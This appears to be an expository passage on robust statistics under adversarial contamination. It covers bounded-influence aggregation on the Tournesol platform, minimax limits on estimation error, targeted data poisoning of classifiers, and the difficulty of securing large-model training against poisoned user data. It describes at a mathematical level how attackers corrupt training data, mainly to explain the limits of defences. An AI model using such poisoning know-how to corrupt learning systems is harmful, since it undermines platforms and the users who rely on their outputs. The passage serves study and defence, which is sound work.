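All averages can hide a targeted attack. If an attacker makes a speech recogniser mishear one person saying one digit, and that recording is one input in a million, the probability of disagreement rises by only a millionth. The person concerned needs a yes-or-no guarantee about a particular input $x$:

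$$h_{L(A(D))}(x)=h_{T(D)}(x)\qquad\text{for every }A\text{ in }\mathcal A.$$

Some algorithms issue certificates of roughly this kind, one prediction at a time. Such a guarantee doesn't cover any other input, and it doesn't make the prediction correct, since the ideal model may be wrong about $x$ too. (A Bayesian learner returns a whole probability distribution, so it needs a distance between distributions.)

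### Breaking down or giving way gradually

Whatever the distance, the size of the error depends on the adversary's budget, and guarantees differ in how they describe this. The breakdown point of a learner at a dataset $D$ of $n$ points is the smallest fraction $k/n$ for which

$$\sup_{D'}\|L(D')-L(D)\|=\infty,$$

where $D'$ ranges over all datasets that differ from $D$ in at most $k$ points. It is $1/n$ for the mean and $\lfloor(n+1)/2\rfloor/n$ for the median.

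The ceiling of about one half applies to any estimator for which adding $R$ to every point adds $R$ to the estimate. Suppose an adversary adds a huge $R$ to half of the points. The corrupted dataset differs in half of its points from the original, and in the other half from the original with every point moved by $R$. An estimator that could withstand both changes would have to stay close to two values that are $R$ apart. *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces* (Bonnet-Weill, Tacchi-Bénard and Zaupa, 2026) extends this classic argument from ordinary space to much more general ones.

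They also criticise the breakdown point because it only separates finite damage from infinite damage, and finite damage can be large. Suppose 1,000 people give a film a score of 0 and another 1,000 give it 100. Any number from 0 to 100 is then a median, and we can break the tie by choosing the one nearest to zero. One more score of 100 moves the median from 0 to 100, even though the median's breakdown point is still about one half.

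A different guarantee limits each contributor's effect directly. *Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) defines a learner as Lipschitz resilient if there is a constant $c$ such that, for every dataset, removing any one contributor changes the output by at most $c$. So $F$ malicious contributors who join the honest ones can shift the output by at most $Fc$. This bound holds for any $F$, even without an honest majority.

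Resilience alone limits the distance between $L(D')$ and $L(D)$, the learner's output on the true data. A bound on the distance from $L(D')$ to the ideal estimate $T(D)$ must also include $\|L(D)-T(D)\|$, the learner's error without an attack. A learner that always outputs 0 is perfectly resilient, so all of its error comes from this added term.

### A video with one reviewer

Tournesol is a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos in pairs and say which should be recommended more widely. Its software turns each person's comparisons into scores, then combines people's scores for each video. Anyone can open an account, so the platform's developers (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022, *Tournesol*) aim to limit how much any one person can affect the result, including through multiple accounts.

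The median is a poor tool for this because many videos have very few reviewers. Hoang (2023) points out in *Secure statistics for collaborative algorithmic governance* that most items on the web are never reviewed. The median of a single voter's score is that voter's score, so a malicious account can give an unrated video any score. The median's breakdown point offers no protection, because the malicious account is the only voter and therefore a majority.

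Allouah and colleagues replace the median with the quadratically regularised median, or QrMed. Given the reported scores $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n$ for a video, it is the number $z$ that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2c}+\sum_{i=1}^n|z-\theta_i|.$$

Without the first term, this would be the ordinary median. One can picture the score as a bead on a line. Each account pulls the bead towards its own report with a force of 1, however far away the report is, and a spring pulls it back towards 0 with force $z/c$. A lone account that reports 1,000 can stretch the spring only until $z/c=1$, so the score stops at $c$. With $c=0.1$, the results are as follows:

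| Reports | Mean | Median | QrMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| one of 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| one of 1, two of −1,000 | −666.3 | −1,000 | −0.1 |
| five of 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| twelve of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| twelve of 1, five of −1,000 | −293.4 | 1 | 0.7 |

The first two rows show the benefit when attackers are in the majority. The third shows the drawback: five honest people who agree completely get only half of the score they asked for, while ten get all of it. In the last row, the honest reviewers outnumber the attackers, and the ordinary median does better.

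QrMed is resilient because removing one account can't move its minimum by more than $c$. The minimum is where the total slope crosses zero, and removing one account changes that slope at any point by at most 1. The total slope increases by at least $1/c$ for each unit that $z$ increases, because the spring term's slope increases by $1/c$ and the slopes of the other terms never decrease.

Bonnet-Weill and colleagues interpret the formula in Bayesian terms. If people's reports follow a Laplace distribution (a two-sided exponential) around a video's true score, and the prior for the true score is a normal distribution centred on 0, then QrMed is the most probable true score given the reports. In the version above, the prior's variance is $c$, so limiting each account's influence more strictly amounts to trusting the prior more.

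The guarantee $Fc$ is most useful for small groups. If 1,000 attackers join 10,000 honest reviewers, it permits a shift of 100, which is too large to help if honest scores mostly lie between −3 and 3. If the honest scores follow a bell curve, extreme reports from these attackers can shift the ordinary median by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. QrMed would do about as well here, because its regularization is weak compared with the pull of thousands of accounts, but its resilience bound doesn't show this.

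### From one score to a whole platform

*Robust Sparse Voting* also contains a guarantee that fits the framework exactly, with the average honest score as the ideal estimate. Its Lipschitz-robustified mean computes a QrMed, clips every report to an interval around it, and averages the clipped reports. The interval widens as more people vote. If all reports lie between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$ and there are at least $8\Delta/c$ of them, the procedure clips nothing and returns the exact mean. Since it is resilient with constant $c$, its output stays within $Fc$ of the honest average when $F$ malicious accounts join at least $8\Delta/c$ honest ones.

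With $\Delta=1$ and $c=0.1$, this takes 80 honest reviewers, and three attackers can then cause an error of at most 0.3. Someone who knew in advance that honest scores lie between −1 and 1 could clip every score to that range and limit the error to about 0.07. The robustified mean has the advantage that it works without this knowledge.

A platform also has to deal with people who use different scales, as when one reviewer's 2 means the same as another's 8. Allouah and colleagues' full algorithm, Mehestan, stretches and shifts each person's scores to match those of others who rated the same items, and then applies QrMed to each item. They prove that the whole procedure is resilient. They also prove that it recovers preferences that everyone shares, up to a change of scale, if every two voters have at least two items in common to which each gave different scores, and if each item has more than

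$$\frac8c\left(\frac{\text{largest difference between true scores}}{\text{smallest nonzero difference}}\right)^2$$

voters. For four items with true scores −2, −1, 1 and 2, and $c=0.1$, that comes to 1,280 voters per item. Halving each voter's influence doubles the number. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether every algorithm faces this trade-off.

The experiments used 150 simulated voters and 300 items, and measured success by the correlation between the output and the true scores. Correlation is another choice of distance, and it ignores any shift or stretch of the whole scale. Setting $c=0.1$ reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest and improved it considerably when some voters were malicious. When voters rated very few items, Mehestan did worse than a simpler method that rescales each voter's scores separately and takes medians.

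A bound proportional to the number of attackers is little use if one person can open a million accounts. The 2024 revision of *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes Tournesol's later scoring pipeline, which therefore gives accounts unequal voting rights. An account gains trust if its email address comes from an organisation that is unlikely to give one person many addresses, or if other users vouch for it. Removing one user's vouches changes the total trust on the platform by at most four times that user's own trust.

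Untrusted accounts still get a vote, but on each video the extra voting rights given to insufficiently trusted accounts can't exceed 2 plus a tenth of the trusted reviewers' total. The pipeline combines scores with a variant of QrMed in which an account with voting right $v$ can shift the result by at most $vc$, and Tournesol uses $c=0.1$. On a video that no trusted user has rated, any number of fake accounts can therefore shift the score by at most 0.2 at this step. (They might also affect the earlier steps that put users on a common scale.)

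The variant targets the 20th percentile of the reviewers' scores instead of the median, to favour videos that most people like over those that half the reviewers love and half hate. Because the spring pulls towards 0, the choice of which videos count as a 0 also matters. Tournesol sets the zero so that about 15% of rated videos fall below it, assuming that volunteers mostly choose good videos to rate.

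For display, the pipeline converts each raw score $x$ into $100x/\sqrt{1+x^2}$, which lies between −100 and 100. An attack that raises raw scores by 0.1 moves a video from 0 to about 10 on this scale, but moves one with a raw score of 3 only from 94.9 to 95.2. The same attack is thus far more visible on an average video than on an excellent one.

By September 2024, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos. Each comparison involves two videos, so each video appeared about 11 times on average, sometimes more than once for the same user. In simulations by Hoang and colleagues, a larger $c$ gave more accurate scores when most users were trustworthy, so the best $c$ depends on how many attackers one expects.

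### Bounded influence and privacy

Limiting what one person's data can change is also the central idea of differential privacy. A randomised procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one person's data and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D_1)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_2)\in S].$$

Lipschitz resilience alone doesn't hide whether someone took part. If one person's rating moves a video's score from exactly 0 to exactly 0.1, everybody can see that someone rated it. But a resilient learner needs only limited random noise to hide one person's effect. Allouah and colleagues add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $c/\varepsilon$. With $c=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.14, and one person's participation can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely.

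That amount is enough for a single published score. Allouah and colleagues state their theorem for the whole list of scores, but the standard rule, as Kamath gives it, sets the noise in proportion to the sum of the changes one person can cause. If one person can move 50 scores by 0.1 each, every score therefore needs 50 times as much noise.

Kamath also contrasts privacy with the usual robustness to contamination. Privacy has to hold for every dataset and mainly concerns changes to one person's data, whereas contamination guarantees assume well-behaved true data and tolerate changes to a constant fraction of it. Lipschitz resilience is closer to privacy in both respects. A private procedure is also somewhat robust, because changing $k$ people's data can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. This limit is meaningful up to about $1/\varepsilon$ people, or ten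 if $\varepsilon=0.1$. Tournesol lets users keep their ratings of a video private, which halves their voting rights on it, but as of 2024 it did not provide differential privacy for the scores it displays.

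## How close to the ideal estimate can any learner get?

Suppose ten accounts vote on whether a website should recommend a video, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Seven vote 0 and three vote 1. Up to three of the accounts may be fakes that an attacker added, and the learner has to estimate the mean of the honest votes. If the fakes are the three 1s, the honest votes are seven 0s, with mean 0. If the fakes are three of the 0s, the honest votes are four 0s and three 1s, with mean 3/7, or about 0.43. The eight other possible combinations give means between these two.

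The best answer is the midpoint, 3/14, or about 0.21. Its error is at most 3/14, and any other answer is further than that from one of the extremes. The mean of the ten reports, 0.3, is off by 0.3 if the three 1s are fake. The median, 0, is off by 3/7 if three of the 0s are fake. More computing power wouldn't help, because the learner receives the same ten reports in every case.

### The general argument

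The ten combinations are the candidate set of the observed dataset $D'$. For any $D'$, write $C(D')$ for this set and collect the ideal estimates $T(D)$ of its members. Suppose two members, $D_1$ and $D_2$, have ideal estimates a distance $w$ apart. By the triangle inequality, every possible output $z$ satisfies

$$\operatorname{dist}(z,T(D_1))+\operatorname{dist}(z,T(D_2))\;\ge\;w,$$

so at least one of the two distances is $w/2$ or more. The attacker can produce $D'$ from either dataset, and the learner returns the same $z$ both times. It is therefore off by at least $w/2$ in one of the two cases.

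The same limit applies to a learner that uses randomness. Its output $Z$ follows a distribution that depends only on $D'$. The inequality holds for every value of $Z$, so it also holds on average, and the expected error is at least $w/2$ for one of the candidates. Zhu and colleagues also show that the probabilities of missing $T(D_1)$ and $T(D_2)$ by at least $w/2$ add up to at least 1, so for one of the candidates an error this large has probability at least one half.

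With more than two candidates, the best answer is the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the ideal estimates, and the worst-case error is the ball's radius. The smallest $\delta$ that any learner can guarantee is this radius for the worst $D'$ that can occur:

$$\delta^*=\sup_{D'}\;\inf_z\;\sup_{D\in C(D')}\operatorname{dist}(z,T(D)).$$

On a line, the radius is half the diameter, which is the largest distance between any two of the ideal estimates. In more dimensions, the radius can be more than half the diameter. If three ideal estimates form a triangle with sides of length 1, the diameter is 1, but the centre is about 0.58 from each corner. For straight-line distance, the radius never exceeds about 0.71 times the diameter. Choosing the output at random does no better than returning the centre, because always returning the average of the random output is at least as good as returning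 the random output itself.

Finding the centre may require examining the whole candidate set. A simpler method is to pick any candidate and return its ideal estimate. The true dataset is also a candidate, so the error is at most the diameter, which is at most twice the best achievable error. In the ten-account example, a learner that picks the candidate with four 0s and three 1s returns 3/7. In the worst case, the true dataset's ideal estimate is 0, and the error is exactly twice the best achievable error.

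The best answer also depends on the attack family. If the attacker had replaced or deleted up to three votes instead of adding them, the same ten reports would give different ranges:

| The attacker may have | Possible true means | Best answer | Unavoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| added up to three votes | 0 to 3/7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| replaced up to three votes | 0 to 6/10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| deleted up to three votes | 3/13 to 6/13 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

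The last two rows rely on every vote being 0 or 1. Without that limit, the votes that the attacker replaced or deleted could have had any value, and the true mean could be anything. When the attacker only adds votes, every honest vote is still in the data, so the learner can work out the range of possible true means without knowing any limit on the votes, but it can't guarantee in advance that the range will be small.

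### The modulus of continuity

A guarantee in advance has to cover every $D'$ the attacker might produce. Suppose the attacker may replace up to $k$ points, and let $\mathcal G$ be the set of datasets that the learner considers possible. If two datasets in $\mathcal G$ differ in at most $2k$ points, the attacker can turn both into the same $D'$ by changing half of these points in one and the other half in the other. Conversely, two candidates for the same $D'$ each differ from it in at most $k$ points, so they differ from each other in at most $2k$. The quantity that matters is therefore

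$$\mathfrak m(2k)=\sup\{\operatorname{dist}(T(D_1),T(D_2)) : D_1,D_2\in\mathcal G\text{ differ in at most }2k\text{ points}\}.$$

Statisticians call this the modulus of continuity, and usually define it for populations instead of datasets. The best possible guarantee $\delta^*$ lies between $\mathfrak m(2k)/2$ and $\mathfrak m(2k)$. The modulus is often easier to calculate than $\delta^*$ because it involves only pairs of possible true datasets, not an attacker or a learner.

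The idea goes back to Donoho and Liu's *The "Automatic" Robustness of Minimum Distance Functionals* (1988). A minimum-distance estimator finds the member of $\mathcal G$ closest to the observed data and returns its parameter. The true member is within the attacker's budget of the observed data, so the closest member must be too, which makes it a candidate for the true one. The estimator doesn't need to know the budget. Donoho and Liu found that it is at most twice as sensitive to contamination as the best estimator that returns the right parameter when there is no contamination, and that its breakdown point is at least half the highest that any such estimator can achieve.

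If $\mathcal G$ contains every possible set of votes from the ten accounts, the set closest to the observed votes is the observed set itself. The estimator then returns the plain mean, whose worst error of 0.3 is 1.4 times the minimum.

These results concern how far contamination can move the estimate, and give little information about how much it varies from sample to sample. In a companion paper, *Pathologies of some Minimum Distance Estimators* (1988), Donoho and Liu studied minimum distance estimates of the mean of a normal distribution. With some distances, including total variation, the estimates could have a very large variance or fail to converge to the right answer, even for populations arbitrarily close to normal. These problems didn't seem to occur with other distances, such as the Hellinger distance.

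Later work extends the same argument to other problems. *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (2021) applies it to estimating the Wasserstein distance between two contaminated populations, where the error is again at least half the modulus. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) uses a variant, the midpoint modulus, to get slightly sharper constants.

The lower bound requires a measure of error that obeys the triangle inequality, and prediction error on the true population may not. Zhu and colleagues construct a classification problem in which the modulus overstates the difficulty by an arbitrarily large factor. In a version with a 5% budget, the two possible populations are A, where 1% of inputs are 1.5 and 9% are 2.5, and B, where these shares are reversed. All of these inputs are positive in A and negative in B, and the populations agree about everything else.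 A rule that calls everything above 2 positive is wrong on only 1% of each population, even though the perfect rule for either is wrong on 10% of the other, which might suggest an unavoidable error of 5%.

### Assumptions that shrink the candidate set

An assumption about the true data shrinks $\mathcal G$, and therefore the candidate set. If the learner correctly assumed that the honest accounts all agree, only one of the ten combinations would remain, the seven 0s, and the error would be zero. If the assumption were wrong, the same answer could be off by 3/7.

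For the mean of a population, Bahng and Zhang compare several assumptions about the true data when an attacker can replace a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points:

| Assumption about the true data | Unavoidable error |
|---|---|
| none | unlimited |
| standard deviation at most $\sigma$ in every direction | of order $\sqrt\varepsilon\,\sigma$ |
| normal, with standard deviation at most $\sigma$ in every direction | of order $\varepsilon\sigma$ |
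| all points equal | 0 |

Two candidate populations are enough to show that the second row can't be improved. Take $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $\sigma=1$, and suppose 99% of the true data are 0s and 1% are 10s. The mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is just under 1. An attacker who replaces the 10s with 0s makes the data look exactly like data from a population of all 0s, whose mean is 0. The learner can't tell the two populations apart, so it can't guarantee an error below 0.05, half the distance between their means.

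Normal distributions have few extreme values, so an attacker can hide less of a difference in means. With the same budget, the attacker can make two normal populations with standard deviation 1 look alike only if their means are within about 0.05 of each other, which gives an unavoidable error of about 0.025. The relative advantage of normality grows as the budget shrinks. At $\varepsilon=0.01\%$, the unavoidable error is 0.00025 for normal populations, compared with 0.005 when the populations need not be normal.

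Zhu and colleagues work with a more general condition called resilience. A population is resilient if deleting any fraction $\eta$ of it moves its mean by at most a small amount $\rho$. If two resilient populations are within total variation distance $\eta$ of each other, we can delete at most a fraction $\eta$ of each and be left with the same common part. Each population's mean is within $\rho$ of the common part's mean, so the two means are within $2\rho$ of each other. This bounds the modulus by $2\rho$ whenever the attacker's budget is at most $\eta/2$. The proof doesn't assume a particular shape for the distribution, only that no small part of it has much influence on the mean.

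### Half or more

Suppose five accounts report 0, five report 1, and up to five may be fakes. The honest reports could be all 0s or all 1s, so the true mean could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The best answer is 1/2, which could still be off by as much as 1/2. A learner could do equally well by ignoring the reports and always answering 1/2.

Bahng and Zhang give the general version. If two populations have means that are far apart, an attacker who controls half of the data can replace half of a sample from either population with draws from the other. Both cases produce the same even mixture, so no learner can tell which population is the true one. This argument applies to every learner, as long as $\mathcal G$ contains both populations, while the earlier argument about the breakdown point applied only to estimators that shift with the data.

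Even when most of the data is corrupt, a learner can be useful if it is allowed to return a short list of estimates, at least one of which must be close to the truth. This is called list-decodable learning. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data is corrupt, a list of length proportional to $1/(1-\varepsilon)$ is enough for estimating a mean, under suitable assumptions. For instance, if the honest accounts all vote 0 or all vote 1, a list of both values contains the right answer, and one vote from a trusted person is enough to identify it.

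The limit of one half assumes that all reports reach one central learner. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, studied computers that train together without a central server and whose messages may take arbitrarily long to arrive. In this setting, tolerating $f$ Byzantine computers requires at least $3f+1$ computers in total, so fewer than a third may be Byzantine.

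### When honest people disagree

The same two-candidate argument gives a limit for vectors, such as the gradients that users' data contribute to the training of a model. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, consider $N$ users who each submit one vector, where $f$ of them may be malicious. The learner has to estimate the mean of the honest vectors. The only thing it knows about them is that they all lie within a distance $\Delta$ of zero. The theorem states that no learner can guarantee a squared error of at most

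$$\frac{f^2}{2(N-f)^2}\,\Delta^2.$$

To prove this, suppose $N-f$ users submit the same vector of length $\Delta$ and the other $f$ submit its opposite. If the smaller group is malicious, the honest mean is the larger group's vector. If the malicious users are instead $f$ members of the larger group, the honest mean is $2f\Delta/(N-f)$ away from that vector. The learner receives the same vectors in both cases, so its error in one of them is at least $f\Delta/(N-f)$. Squaring this gives a lower bound twice as large as the theorem's.

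Setting $N=10$ and $f=3$ gives the earlier seven-and-three example. Votes of 0 and 1 are each 1/2 from their midpoint, so $\Delta=1/2$ and $f\Delta/(N-f)=3/14\approx 0.21$, which matches the unavoidable error in that example. The theorem as stated would give only about 0.15.

$\Delta$ measures how far apart the honest vectors could be, and the actual vectors may be much closer together. $\Delta$ also tends to grow with the number of parameters, which makes the bound more serious for large models. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that heterogeneity is the main obstacle to secure learning. Learning can be made secure if most users are honest and every honest user supplies enough data from a shared distribution.

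They doubt that this describes the data behind language models. People would finish the sentence "the greatest tennis player of all time is" with different names, even if each of them supplied a million sentences. Some differences between users come from small datasets and shrink as each user supplies more data, but differences of opinion remain. A malicious user can therefore submit something an honest user might well have written.

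### The best error rates in classification

In classification, a deterministic rule always gives an input the same label, so it can't return a midpoint between two candidates. Blanc and colleagues cite two classic results on the best error such rules can achieve, both of which hold for almost any class of rules. Kearns and Li showed in 1993 that this error is $\eta/(1-\eta)$ under malicious noise at rate $\eta$, where the attacker controls a random share of the examples. Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz showed in 2002 that it is $2\eta$ under nasty noise, where the attacker chooses which examples to corrupt.

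Both limits come from a single input that appears many times in the data. For nasty noise, suppose this input makes up a fraction $2\eta$ of the population and two possible rules differ only in its label. The attacker changes the label on half of its copies, which is a fraction $\eta$ of the data and the most it is allowed to change. The data then contain equally many copies with each label, whichever rule is true. A deterministic rule has to pick one label, so in the worst case it is wrong on a fraction $2\eta$ of the population.

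With malicious noise at rate 0.3, a sample of ten examples might contain seven genuine ones and three fakes. Suppose three of the genuine ones contain the repeated input, and the attacker uses the three fakes to give it the opposite label. The input makes up 3/7 of the genuine data, so a rule that picks the wrong label for it has error 3/7. A rule that tosses a coin for this input has half that error on average, 3/14. These two values are the diameter and the radius, respectively, from the voting example.

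Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, works out how much randomised rules gain in general. The following rates are the best possible, up to a small excess that vanishes as the sample grows:

| Attack | Deterministic rule | Randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
| malicious noise | $\eta/(1-\eta)$ | $\tfrac12\,\eta/(1-\eta)$ |
| nasty noise, unknown distribution of inputs | $2\eta$ | $\tfrac32\,\eta$ |
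| nasty noise, known distribution of inputs | $2\eta$ | $\eta$ |
| changes to labels only | $2\eta$ | $\eta$ |

For malicious noise, researchers had known since 1999 that no rule could guarantee an error below half of $\eta/(1-\eta)$, but with samples of reasonable size they could only get the error down to six sevenths of $\eta/(1-\eta)$. The improvement from randomising matters when some inputs are common. If no single input is common, one can make the random choice for each input in advance, and the resulting deterministic rule does about as well as the randomised one.

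The $\tfrac32\eta$ is surprising, because comparing two candidates gives a lower bound of only $\eta$. Blanc's proof uses many candidates. Suppose $\eta$ is 10%. Two inputs, A and B, each make up about 10% of the true data, and the rest is spread thinly over thousands of other inputs. The attacker replaces almost all copies of B with wrongly labeled copies of A. B is now as rare as the thousands of other inputs, and its remaining copies have the wrong label. About half of A's labels are now wrong, so the learner can only guess and is wrong on A half the time, which adds 5% to its error. The learner can't tell B from the other rare inputs, nearly all of which have correct labels. It does best to trust all of them, so it gets B wrong, which adds another 10%. The total error is 15%.

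A learner given the true frequency of each input would detect that B was missing, so the limit falls to $\eta$ when the distribution of inputs is known. An uncorrupted sample of unlabeled inputs is enough to lower the limit this way.

Blanc also proves that no single learner achieves the best rate against both malicious noise and label changes, even with unlimited data, so the best learner depends on what the attacker can do.

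### When the attacker knows the question

These error rates are averages, so they don't bound the error on a single input that an attacker targets, such as the attacker's own loan application. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) study this kind of attack in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*. The attacker sees the test input before replacing up to a fraction $\eta$ of the training data, and the learner doesn't know which input is the target. The error is the probability that the attacker can force a mistake on a randomly drawn test input.

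The best achievable error depends on the VC dimension of the class of rules. The VC dimension $d$ is the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way, and it measures how flexible the class is. If some rule in the class labels all the true data correctly, the best achievable error is proportional to $d\eta$. One learner's error never exceeds $42\,d\eta$, and no learner can guarantee an error below $d\eta/32$ (or below 1%, if that is smaller). These bounds establish the dependence on $d$, but the true constant could be anywhere between 1/32 and 42.

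For the lower bound, Hanneke and colleagues take $d$ inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. One of them is very common, and each of the others has probability $\eta/2$. The true labels are random, so knowing one input's label doesn't help the learner predict another's. If the test input is one of the rare ones, it probably appears in the training data fewer than $\eta n$ times, where $n$ is the number of examples. The attacker can then relabel every copy of it, and the learner can do no better than guess.

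With $\eta=0.1\%$ and $d=101$, the hundred rare inputs together make up 5% of the population. An attacker who doesn't know the test input has enough budget to relabel about two of them, while one who knows it can use the whole budget on that input. In a large sample, nearly all of the 5% is therefore vulnerable, and no learner can guarantee an error much below 2.5%. Under ordinary nasty noise at the same rate, a deterministic rule can keep its error to about 0.2%.

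If no rule in the class fits the true data perfectly, a targeted attack does even more damage. For any deterministic learner, some population and attack make the error at least about twice that of the best rule in the class. The proof reduces the task to predicting the next toss of a biased coin from earlier tosses. As the bias changes, the learner's prediction has to switch from tails to heads at some point, and near that point altering a few tosses can change the prediction. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether randomised learners can avoid this extra error.

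### Why more data does not remove the error

If the attacker's share of the data stays the same, collecting more data doesn't remove the error the attacker can cause. Suppose 700 reports are 0, 300 are 1, and up to 300 of the 1,000 are fake. The true mean could be anywhere from 0 to 3/7. With unlimited data, the learner would know that exactly 30% of all reports are 1s, but that could happen in two ways. Every honest person might report 0 while all the fakes are 1s, or 3/7 of honest people might report 1 while all the fakes are 0s, since 70% of 3/7 is 30%.

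*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) states this for populations in general. If an attacker contributes a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data, no learner can distinguish two populations whose total variation distance is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$, which is 3/7 for $\varepsilon=0.3$. In most of the problems the paper studies, the best squared error is roughly the larger of the error without an attack, which shrinks as the sample grows, and a term proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, which doesn't depend on the sample size.

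For the population of 0s and 10s with a 1% attacker, the unavoidable error was at least 0.05. The sampling error of the mean already falls to 0.05 at 400 points, so increasing the sample from 400 to a million points can't help much.

More data helps if the attacker can fake only a fixed number of points. With 700 reports of 0, 300 of 1 and at most three fakes, the true mean lies between 0.298 and 0.301, so the unavoidable error is about 0.0015.

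Verified data can also shrink the candidate set. If someone confirms that one of the three original 1s came from an honest account, at most two of them can be fake. The lowest possible mean rises from 0 to 1/8, and the unavoidable error falls from 0.21 to 0.15. Confirming one of the seven 0s wouldn't change the range, because three of the six unverified 0s could still be fake.

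## Which algorithms come close to the limits?

For estimating a single number, a very simple method called the trimmed mean comes close to the limits. It sorts the data, discards the $k$ smallest and the $k$ largest values, and averages the rest, where $k$ is the number of points the attacker may have replaced. With 2, 3, 3, 3, 104 and $k=1$, it discards the 2 and the 104 and returns 3. Any false value that survives the trimming lies within the range of the genuine values, because the $k+1$ largest values always include a genuine one, and so do the $k+1$ smallest.

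Trimming also discards genuine extreme values, which causes some error even without an attack. If 99% of the true data are 0s and 1% are 10s, trimming 1% from each end removes all the 10s and gives a mean of 0 instead of 0.1. This error of 0.1 is twice the unavoidable error of 0.05 for this example.

The survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) gives error rates for estimating a mean when an attacker replaces a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points. If the learner knows only that the standard deviation is at most $\sigma$, the trimmed mean's error is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon\,\sigma$. If extreme values are also no more common than in a normal distribution, the error is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}\,\sigma$. No estimator can improve on either rate by more than a constant factor under the same assumptions. For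 exactly normal data, the median does slightly better, with an error of order $\varepsilon\sigma$.

### Many coordinates

In the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates, taking the median of each coordinate gave a straight-line error of about 1 when an attacker replaced 1% of the data. Trimming each coordinate does no better. Suppose the genuine coordinates are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every false point is $(1,1,\dots,1)$. Trimming keeps these points because 1 is an ordinary value in any single coordinate, so the error is again about 1. In general, coordinate-wise methods can have an error of order $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, although an error of order $\varepsilon$ is possible.

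Discarding the points furthest from the rest doesn't help, because genuine and false points are both typically about $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$ away from the mean. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, also moves by about 1 under this attack.

The false points stand out along the diagonal direction $(1,1,\dots,1)/100$, where each of them projects to 100 while the genuine points have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner doesn't know in advance to look in that direction, but the Tukey median, from 1975, takes every direction into account. A candidate point's score is the smallest share of the data that a flat cut through it can leave on one side, and the Tukey median is the point with the highest score. For normal data, its error is of order $\varepsilon$ plus the usual sampling error, but computing it is NP-hard, and no known algorithm can do it quickly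 in many dimensions.

According to Kamath, every method known before 2016 had either a running time that grew exponentially with the number of coordinates or an error that grew with that number. In 1997 Huber complained that the robust regression methods of the time seemed impractical even for a table of 2,000 rows and 50 columns.

### Spectral filtering

Two teams found efficient methods in 2016. Ilias Diakonikolas, Gautam Kamath and four colleagues removed the error's dependence on dimension, while Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala reduced it to a factor of $\sqrt{\log d}$. Both methods avoid having to identify every false point, which would be hopeless. False points scattered in random directions mostly cancel out, so the learner only has to deal with those that pull the mean the same way. These points increase the variance in that direction.

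To see by how much, suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of false points moves the mean by $\delta$. They must lie about $\delta/\varepsilon$ from the true mean on average in that direction, which adds at least about

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2=\frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon}$$

to the variance. With $\varepsilon=1\%$, moving the mean by 1 adds 100 to a variance that should be 1. Moving it by 0.1 still doubles the variance.

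Spectral filtering looks for this excess. For normal data with variance 1 in every direction, Kamath gives these steps:

1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining points.
2. Find the direction $v$ in which the points vary most. This is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and its eigenvalue is the variance in that direction.
3. If this variance is at most $1+C\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$, for a suitable constant $C$, return the mean.
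4. Otherwise, project the points onto $v$, and find a distance from the centre beyond which there are far more points than a normal distribution would produce. Remove those points and return to step 1.

Suppose a million points include 10,000 false ones, all 5 standard deviations out in the same direction. They move the mean by 0.05 and raise the variance in that direction to about 1.24. Removing every point more than 4 standard deviations out should eliminate all 10,000 false points and only about 60 genuine ones. If the false points were only 2 standard deviations out, the variance would be about 1.03. This is below the limit of 1.046 for $C=1$, so the algorithm would keep them and return a mean that is off by about 0.02.

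The proof relies on a condition called stability, which is similar to resilience. A dataset is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-stable if removing any fraction $\varepsilon$ of it leaves points whose mean is within $\delta$ of the true mean and whose variance around the true mean is within $\delta^2/\varepsilon$ of 1 in every direction. Diakonikolas and Kane show that if the true data are stable and the observed data have variance at most $1+\lambda$ in every direction, then the observed mean is within order $\delta+\sqrt{\varepsilon\lambda}$ of the true mean. This holds whatever the attacker did, so the algorithm can safely stop at step 3. When it doesn't stop, stability ensures that a well-chosen cut removes more false points than genuine ones.

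The guarantee also holds relative to the ideal estimate $T(D)$, the average of the clean sample. Stability implies that $T(D)$ is within $\delta$ of the true mean, so the output is within order $\delta$ of $T(D)$.

The achievable error and the necessary sample size depend on the true data:

| True data | Points needed | Error of efficient methods | Best possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal, variance 1 | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ | $\varepsilon$ |
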